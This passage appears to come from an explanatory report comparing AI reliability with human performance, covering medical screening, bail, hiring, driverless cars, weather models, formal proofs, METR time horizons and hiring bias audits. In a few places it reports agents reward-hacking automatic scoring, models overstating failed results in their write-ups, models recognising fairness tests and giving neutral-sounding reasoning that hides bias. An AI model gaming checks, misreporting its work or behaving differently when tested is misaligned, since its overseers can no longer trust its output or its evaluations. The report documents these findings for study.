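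Other studies suggest that the radiologists' work was necessary. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared how two versions of the same software scored past mammograms without a radiologist's help. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of the interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening.

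The simulation in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* estimated that AI alone would miss 85 cancers, compared with 144 for conventional reading by two radiologists. But AI alone would also raise far more false alarms, and the results favoured having radiologists use the AI as an assistant.

### Assistance that did not help

An accurate machine doesn't always make its users more accurate. Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and his colleagues ran a randomised trial, published in 2026, in which 1,298 British adults read descriptions of medical problems. They had to name a possible cause and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some could consult one of three language models, and the control group used whatever they normally would at home.

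The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average when given the descriptions directly. People who consulted the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. They did no better than the control group at this or at deciding what to do. Many omitted important details when they described the problem, and many left the model's correct suggestions out of their final answer. Testing the models alone would not have revealed these failures. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and a newer one might ask better questions.

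Doctors can have similar trouble. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 American physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had GPT-4 seem to have made too little use of good advice, unlike the people in the earlier experiments on over-reliance, who accepted wrong advice.

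Radiologists in the Swedish trial had a much simpler job. The software analyzed the same image they did, so nobody had to describe the case to it, and its output was a number and some marks. This may partly explain why the assistance helped, but the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Bail decisions and the missing outcomes

Decisions about people are harder to study because the decision determines which outcomes researchers can see. A court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime while awaiting trial only if a judge releases that defendant, and an employer learns how well an applicant works only after hiring them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

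Suppose a judge sees 100 young defendants. The judge jails 40 because they behave threateningly in court and releases the other 60, 6 of whom are rearrested. If the records don't mention behaviour in court, a model trained on the released defendants will put the risk for all 100 at 10%. If half of the 40 would also have been rearrested had they been released, the true risk is 26%. Testing the model on other released defendants wouldn't expose the mistake.

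Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues partly avoided this problem in their 2018 study of bail in New York City, discussed earlier. They relied on some judges being more lenient than others, although the judges see broadly similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers take the lenient judges' 90, whose outcomes they know, and let the model choose 10 of them to jail, so they never have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. If the remaining 80 commit fewer crimes than the 80 released by the strict judges, the model is better than those judges at choosing whom to jail.

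By this test, the model chose better than the judges. The judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. But the method can only test decisions that are stricter than the most lenient judges', and it is valid only if strict and lenient judges see similar cases. It also doesn't show what judges would do if they had the model's predictions.

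A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether giving a judge a risk score made bail decisions more accurate. The judge received the score in a randomly chosen half of the cases and decided the rest without it. The score came from the Public Safety Assessment, a points system based on a defendant's age and criminal record. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and their colleagues reported in 2024 that the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about whether to require cash bail. Automatically following the system's recommendations would generally have produced less accurate decisions than the judge's.

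Random assignment lets this kind of trial compare decisions made with and without the score, even though nobody knows how many of the jailed defendants would have offended if released. Suppose a judge sees the score for a random half of 2,000 defendants and releases 700 from each half. Of those released, 120 offend in the half without the score and 100 in the half with it. Because chance should have divided the likely offenders about equally between the halves, the score must have led the judge to jail about 20 more people who would have offended and 20 fewer who would not.

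The two bail studies don't really contradict each other. New York's model used machine learning on hundreds of thousands of local cases, whereas the Wisconsin score is a simple points system. The New York study was also a simulation, so it left out how judges respond to a score. They may ignore it or already know most of the information it provides. The Wisconsin result shows that giving judges a score may not achieve any of the improvement that the New York study found was possible.

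### AI in hiring

Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. A formula turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red rating, which managers could overrule. In results published in 2018, people hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15% longer than those hired before. Managers who overruled the ratings more often hired workers who left sooner. If these managers had been acting on good information that the test missed, their hires should have stayed longer, so they seem to have overruled it too often. Length of stay is only a proxy for good work, though a useful one in jobs where staff turnover is expensive.

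A larger and more recent experiment, reported by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel in 2025, tested AI as an interviewer with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, mostly in the Philippines. The recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those a human interviewed, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be in the job after a month. Of the applicants given a choice, 78% chose the AI.

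Counting every applicant, including those who were rejected, avoids the missing-outcome problem for the overall comparison. Job starts and one-month retention rose by almost the same proportion. The AI interviews therefore seem to have helped recruiters find more suitable people, but new workers in both groups were about equally likely to stay. A month is also a short time to judge an employee. Because human recruiters made the final decisions, the experiment does not show whether an AI system would choose well on its own.

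### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driving offers a cleaner comparison, because crashes become known whether a person or a machine is driving. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, regularly publishes an analysis of its crashes. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were in 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured someone, than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

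| Crashes with any reported injury, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must send to the federal road safety regulator. The human figures come from police records and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, with more weight on the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. The analysis includes crashes regardless of fault, and injuries to anyone involved. Human drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo raises the human rate by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%, so the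 conclusion doesn't depend on it.

Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. A figure such as "90% fewer" therefore depends as much on drivers in San Francisco as on the software, and it would be a mistake to expect the same percentage in a town with safer roads.

A company has an interest in the result of such an analysis, even when it publishes the data and its methods have passed peer review. The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Its researchers studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). They first removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't crashes, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police.

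By that standard Waymo's cars had 64 crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives their rate as 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. For crashes with injuries, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than the human one in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles. The check is not fully independent, because IIHS had to rely on Waymo's crash reports and on mileage that the company discloses voluntarily. Other operators don't disclose their mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate for them.

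Part of the reduction in injuries has nothing to do with driving skill, because driverless cars often have nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all operators and found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among crashes above a severity threshold, 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%. Airbags inflate whether or not there is a passenger, so empty cars are unlikely to explain most of the result.

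Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end collisions, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers, the two are equally common. This supports the idea that the software is better than human drivers at avoiding crashes of its own making, unless it brakes in ways that make other vehicles more likely to hit it. Jang found no sign of such braking in how the cars were moving at impact, but the data can't rule it out.

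### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways because it has driven too little there for reliable statistics. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident, another car tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state barred Waymo from freeways, calling its operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city but kept operating on ordinary streets.

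Nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, but similar incidents had already led Waymo to pause the service in May, and its cars kept entering construction zones after it made corrections and resumed the service. Waymo later recalled all its driverless cars, which numbered 4,488 according to Rivers (*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). When it announced the recall, it was still working on a remedy for closed freeway lanes (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

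A closed lane is an example of Meehl's broken leg, because cones and police cars override the usual meaning of an open road. Most human drivers understand this at once, but some also drive into closures, and without rates for both people and self-driving cars, we can't tell from the incidents which do so more often. The incidents do show that a system can perform well on average and still have a specific weakness. They don't refute the 82% figure, since they happened on freeways and it covers only surface streets, but for the same reason the figure is no reassurance about them.

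Because Waymo's cars run largely the same software, a situation that confuses one is likely to confuse the others, as the three cars in one closure suggest. But when a human driver misreads a set of cones, the next driver may well read them correctly.

### When the human error rate is the right comparison

If a person would otherwise do the job, the person's error rate is the natural standard. A hospital that rejects software with a 5% error rate because it isn't perfect, and keeps a procedure with a 10% error rate, chooses to make twice as many errors. Waymo cites a modelling study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which found that allowing driverless cars once they are slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied automated vehicles, told Sataua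 that human drivers are a reasonable starting point but that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. He may be right about what the public will accept, but that doesn't mean people are better off with the more dangerous option in the meantime.

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the comparison is less informative when the alternative is a careful, sober driver. If drunk drivers covered 2% of the miles and had a third of the injury crashes, the rate for everyone else would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, still nearly four times Waymo's. No one has good figures for the miles that sober drivers cover, so the real adjustment is unknown. An analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles used a stricter benchmark. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026),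 Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

The comparison can also mislead when a machine changes how much of something people do. Waymo argues that its service could increase total crashes only if it increased overall driving by more than 80%, but that calculation is wrong. At the rates in the table, a robotaxi would have to drive about 5.6 miles for each human mile it replaced before injuries rose. If the ride replaced a train journey, however, the human driver's crash rate would be irrelevant, and the first extra mile would add some risk. Similarly, when cheap AI screening reaches patients or job applicants whom nobody would have assessed before, the alternative is no assessment, and the screening should be judged by whether its errors do more harm than its correct answers do good.

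When a machine assists a person, the right comparison is between the person's performance with and without it. The physicians' trial shows how far that result can differ from the machine's score on its own. Even a bail score that outperforms the judge does not settle the earlier question of how much risk justifies jail.

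## Whether high reliability is confined to narrow tasks

Breast-screening software and driverless taxis each do one job and compare well with people at it. Language models and agents, which attempt almost any task, have a much more uneven record. The common conclusion that AI is highly reliable only on narrow tasks is roughly right for some systems, but "narrow" covers several properties that don't always occur together.

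Narrow tasks have the advantages of a limited range of inputs, a fixed form of output and a settled standard of correctness. Often, someone can also check an output before relying on it, and people soon learn whether it was right.

| | Range of inputs | Form of output | Settled standard | Feedback | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | Fixed | Fixed | Yes | Hours or days | No |
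| Predicting a child's grades at 15 | Fixed | Fixed | Yes | Years | No |
| Writing a formal proof | Almost unlimited | Open | Yes | Almost immediate | Yes |
| Choosing the better of two research proposals | Almost unlimited | Fixed | Partly | Years, if ever | No |

The predictions of teenagers' grades described earlier were poor, even though they used the same facts about every child and had a clear right answer. Machines now write formal proofs very well, though these can be about any part of mathematics and run to any length. So a narrow task is neither necessary nor sufficient for machines to perform well.

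### Forecasting the weather

Weather forecasting is probably the best case for specialised systems. Conventional forecasts start from measurements of the atmosphere and use a supercomputer to solve the equations of physics, whereas AI weather models learn from decades of past weather. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours ahead. It then uses that prediction to make the next one, and 40 such steps give a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

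In 2024, Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a later model, GenCast, with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely weather. GenCast did better on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. That percentage measures how often GenCast beat the ensemble, not how large its advantage was or how often its forecasts were right. But the European Centre was impressed enough by the general approach to start running its own AI model alongside the physics-based one in February 2025.

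Hurricanes are a harder test. In the 2025 Atlantic season, five-day forecasts from a Google DeepMind model misplaced storms by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model, according to a preliminary analysis by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. The American model performed poorly that year, so the gap is larger than it would be against the best physics-based forecasts.

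In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They removed all Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones from the records, trained the model FourCastNet on the rest, and tested it on Category 5 storms. The model consistently forecast much weaker storms, and underestimating a storm is the more dangerous error. But when the researchers removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast strong storms there, apparently because it had learned enough from other oceans.

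Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found a related weakness in 2025, using real record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The European Centre's physics-based model predicted these events better than leading AI models, which tended to underestimate how extreme conditions would become. The AI models' errors grew as events went further beyond the old record. The equations of physics still apply to an unprecedented heatwave, but a pattern learned from past weather may not. Record-breaking events are so rare that a model can fail on them and still have the best average score.

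A system can reduce this danger by marking its doubtful outputs. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, gives each residue (a link in the protein's chain) a confidence score from 0 to 100. Biologists can give more weight to stretches that score above 90 and little to those below 50. Even high scores call for some caution, because Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues reported in 2024 that about a tenth of the most confident predictions had substantial errors.

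### Proofs that a computer can check

General language models have had some of their greatest successes in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and other mathematicians took months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, the company's language model, wrote a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, including 29,500 intermediate theorems.

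The earlier calculation for long tasks shows how much this depended on checking. If Claude had been 99.9% likely to get each intermediate theorem right, and nothing had caught its mistakes, its chance of getting them all right would have been 0.999²⁹⁵⁰⁰, less than one in a trillion.

AI is also settling open questions, whereas Fermat's theorem already had a proof. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges someone must follow to get from one corner of a many-dimensional shape to another. The researcher Sophie Huiberts recounted in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* (2026) that Lean's proof checker accepted the disproof.

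Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense". A proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model tries again. Because the checker is a small, verified program, a false proof has almost no chance of being accepted.

That last condition is essential. Suppose a model gets a hard problem right on 1% of its attempts and keeps trying until a check accepts an answer. If the check accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, about half of accepted answers will be wrong, just as half the flags were false alarms when 1 in 100 people had a condition. If the model got an easier problem right half the time, the same check would leave only about 1% of accepted answers wrong. Hard problems therefore need much stricter checks than easy ones.

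Most automatic tests of software are less strict than a proof checker. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has to search its results for "reward hacks", in which an agent satisfies the automatic scoring without properly doing the task. Human reviewers then examine the suspicious runs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In separate work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

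### What a proof about software guarantees

Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs to see whether it crashes. They can never try every possible input. Even a 10-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values, which would take 38 million years to test at a billion per second.

A proof can cover every input to a program, but writing one for a substantial program used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, some of which it had to fix before it could complete a proof.

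EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzzing program feeds inputs into a library. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition programmers write into the code to catch mistakes).

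This guarantee is much stronger than any amount of fuzzing could give, but it is quite specific. A library that decoded every photograph as a black square would pass as long as it never crashed. The proofs don't cover larger inputs or code that the entry points never reach. They also rely on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system and of RISC-V, a family of chips that most laptops don't use. If a real machine behaves differently from the model, the program could still crash.

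Even if nobody reads the proof, somebody has to read the statement it proves and decide whether that is what they wanted to know. This is fairly easy for Fermat's theorem, which fits on one line, but there is no agreed way to write "this software is secure" as a formal statement.

### Work without an answer key

Few intellectual tasks are less like formal proof than choosing promising research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model's choices agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans.

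On only 92 pairs, someone tossing a coin would do as well as the best model about one time in 25, so it isn't certain that the model had any skill. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the 17-point gap between the model and humans. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reports a rerun in which two other recent models scored close to chance. The rerun gives no sign of improvement, though it doesn't prove that newer models are worse, because the original 60% may have been partly luck.

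The task was narrow in that the model only had to pick one of two proposals, but this did little to make it reliable without a settled standard for the right choice. If humans agree with the labels only 77% of the time, some of the disagreements probably reflect reasonable differences of opinion, and a model's "errors" are harder to interpret than a wrong birthday or an invalid proof.

Other tests of open-ended work have had similar results. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, although two of them had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). METR had models design new tests of AI and score philosophical arguments. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the models scored the arguments worse than humans did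 (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

The same article also reports clear progress in designing tests. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. It is a little unclear how a design can be above the bar and still not useful, but it might competently test something nobody needs to measure.

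Companies that use agents heavily still leave much of this kind of work to people. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

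### Checkable results that are hard to get

AI can be unreliable even at tasks whose results are easy to check, because checking a result can be much easier than producing it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described a test in which models tried to invent a way of training AI as good as a recent human invention they had not seen. The researchers could measure success by training a model with each method and comparing the gains. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the human method.

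The models' write-ups overstated their results, so a manager would have had to look at the measurements to learn that the attempts had largely failed. Being able to check the results made the failure detectable, but it did not give the models a good idea. Each check also took a lot of resources, so the models could not make millions of attempts, as they can with short proofs.

METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found a similar limit in the public record. METR traced past improvements on seven problems with clear measures of success, including text compression, chess and efficient matrix multiplication. As of August 2026, none showed a clear speed-up comparable to those in mathematics and in finding software vulnerabilities, although language models had contributed to the records for two of them. People may already have found most of the easy improvements on such problems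 over decades of work.

Models also have trouble with perception and movement. METR (2026) reports that models could handle mathematics and software tasks of about the same length, measured by how long people need for them. When models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, the tasks they could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models saw poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, could manage only about two minutes' worth of making coffee in the real world, even though the result is easy to check.

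### Success half the time, and most of the time

METR measures progress with the time horizon. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work without help. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

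Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, by November 2026, the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. But models fail about half the time on tasks at their horizon, and few organisations would give a day's work to an employee with that failure rate.

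Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. On METR's curve, the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. The horizon *h* at any success rate *p* therefore follows from these two figures:

*h*(*p*) = *h*(50%) × [*h*(80%)/*h*(50%)]ᵏ, where *k* = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]/ln 4

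The table extends GPT-5's curve to higher success rates and applies the same slope to a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours.

| Chance of success | GPT-5 (2025) | Model with a 27-hour horizon, if the slope is the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 6 minutes |

The figures for 90% and 99% are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. An agent given a shorter task in that range may therefore be less likely to succeed than METR's curve predicts.

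The individual 50% horizons are also uncertain, more so than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them under different assumptions about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Reliability varies even among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who could recognise the tasks in the first group could rely on GPT-5 for them.

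The trend also suggests that high reliability may be delayed rather than out of reach. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons grew at similar rates. If that continues and the slope in the table is right, the 80% horizon will reach the current 50% horizon in about nine months, and the 99% horizon will reach it in about two and a half years.

METR's tasks are cleaner than most work, as they have clear instructions, are scored automatically and need no background knowledge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons based on such tasks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam's ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the same models, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer. The comparison is rough because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from another capability index, and some of the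 tasks employees gave agents may have been impossible.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports other figures from the same OpenAI study, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, so their 50% horizon was probably two or three hours. That is at least ten times Naam's 80% horizon, whereas GPT-5's 50% horizon on METR's tasks was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. This suggests that in real work agents fail at many short tasks as well, perhaps because an unclear request is a problem at any length. Success also varied greatly by type of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

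### Whether "checkable" is a better boundary

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. There is good reason to expect such a gap, because developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. A computer can score proofs or code millions of times, but it may take years to find out whether a new research direction is any good. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on measures of programming and mathematics, but warns that harder-to-verify tasks may not have had the same speed-up.

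Progress on hard-to-score tasks counts against the strongest version of this view. Models are improving at designing tests of AI, and Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks more generally. The gap could still be growing if models are improving faster on verifiable tasks, but nobody can measure it very well. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Part of the apparent gap could come from comparing precise scores on verifiable tasks with the opinions of a few experts on the rest.

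For language models and agents, "checkable" describes the boundary of high reliability better than "narrow". It explains how a general model can complete a proof with tens of thousands of steps and yet do little better than chance at choosing between two proposals. But people get reliable results on checkable tasks by rejecting bad ones, and the training-method experiment shows that there may be no good ones to accept.

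Whether an output can be checked is a less helpful test for predictive systems. Nobody can check tomorrow's forecast today, and a radiologist can't know at screening which women will later develop cancer. People can rely on a weather model because forecasters have compared thousands of its past predictions, made under conditions similar to today's, with what happened. That record gives an error rate for forecasts in general, so it is least useful for an unprecedented storm. People don't need a record of similar theorems to rely on a proof checker, because it tests each proof directly.

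Much open-ended work has no conclusive check and no long record of similar cases, but parts of it often have one or the other. In a market report, for example, a computer can recalculate the totals and a reader can look up the sources. A computer can't determine whether the advice is good, so someone who knows the market has to judge it, and that person may also be wrong.

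## Audits for systematic bias

A system with a good track record can still make errors more often for some groups than for others. For example, a system that is 95% accurate overall could be 97% accurate for the majority and only 80% accurate for a minority that makes up 12% of cases. Researchers look for such differences with two main kinds of audit.

### Paired audits and group audits

In a paired audit, researchers give a system two versions of a case that differ in one detail, such as the name on a job application, and compare the outputs. Any consistent difference must come from that detail. But the audit shows only how the system responds under test conditions. In actual use, the same system may have different instructions, receive more information about each applicant, or pass its output to a human reviewer.

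In a group audit, researchers use cases with known answers to compare error rates across groups. If the cases come from a system in use, the audit shows which groups its errors affect more often, but not why. The known answers have to be equally reliable for every group. Researchers also have to choose which error rate to compare, because groups with different base rates generally can't be equal on all of them.

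A system can pass one kind of audit and fail the other. The health-spending software described earlier did not use race, so changing a patient's race would not have affected its output, but Obermeyer and colleagues found its bias by comparing groups.

### Names on job applications

Economists have long run paired audits of employers by sending them matching applications under different names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) repeated one such study with 14 language models. Each model received 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs in the United States. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model answered yes or no to offering a phone interview.

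GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models reversed the racial bias. That is plausible, but the comparison includes only one earlier model.

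More realistic tests can produce larger gaps. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet hardly discriminated in a simple hiring test when told not to. When the researchers added details about the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' written reasoning gave neutral-sounding justifications, so reading it would not have exposed the bias. Removing names would not have been enough to prevent the bias, because the models also responded to the colleges applicants had attended.

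Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, found a bias in the other direction when they asked five models to estimate salaries. They made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and had each model read them in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Besides changing the name, the researchers added stereotyped descriptions, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. In a smaller test with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

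These results don't necessarily contradict each other. A model could select women for interview more often and still predict lower pay for them, perhaps because its training text reflects real differences in pay. An employer that used one model for both tasks could then favour women for interviews but underpay those it hired.

### How the test affects the result

The newest models in these studies show the least bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and emergency triage. The researchers planned 36 comparisons between white names and those of other groups. Even with no bias, that many tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about two false alarms on average, so they applied a stricter standard, which no difference met. For decisions about whom to shortlist, the data rule out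 a gap between Black and white names of much more than half a percentage point.

Being first on the list improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, at least as much as any demographic effect the researchers measured. An employer could remove that advantage by shuffling the list.

Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models can detect a test. When four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked all four equally, and when asked the request's purpose, they described it as a fairness test 89% of the time. A model's behaviour in such an obvious test may not predict its behaviour at work. The researchers therefore also ran a disguised version, in which the applications differed in quality and each racial group had strong and weak candidates equally often. Only 2% of the models' answers then mentioned a fairness test.

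Audits can also mistake random variation for bias. Auditors often compare the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups with the gap between two runs of the same case, which measures random variation. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentFairBench* that the highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers. An audit of six groups could therefore report a disparity "more than twice the noise" for a model with no bias. They made this mistake in an early draft. After correcting it, they found a small effect in some of the hiring tests, where names suggesting white men scored lowest.

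Audit results also depend on which cue signals a person's identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different signals of the same identity, such as a name or an explicit statement, change models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one model gave an underqualified applicant a lower score with either a male or a female name than with no name, a difference that comparing only male and female names would not have shown.

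### Loans and medical treatment

A model that favours a group in one task may disadvantage it in another. For *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications. Each application appeared twice with the same applicant finances, once with its real neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area.

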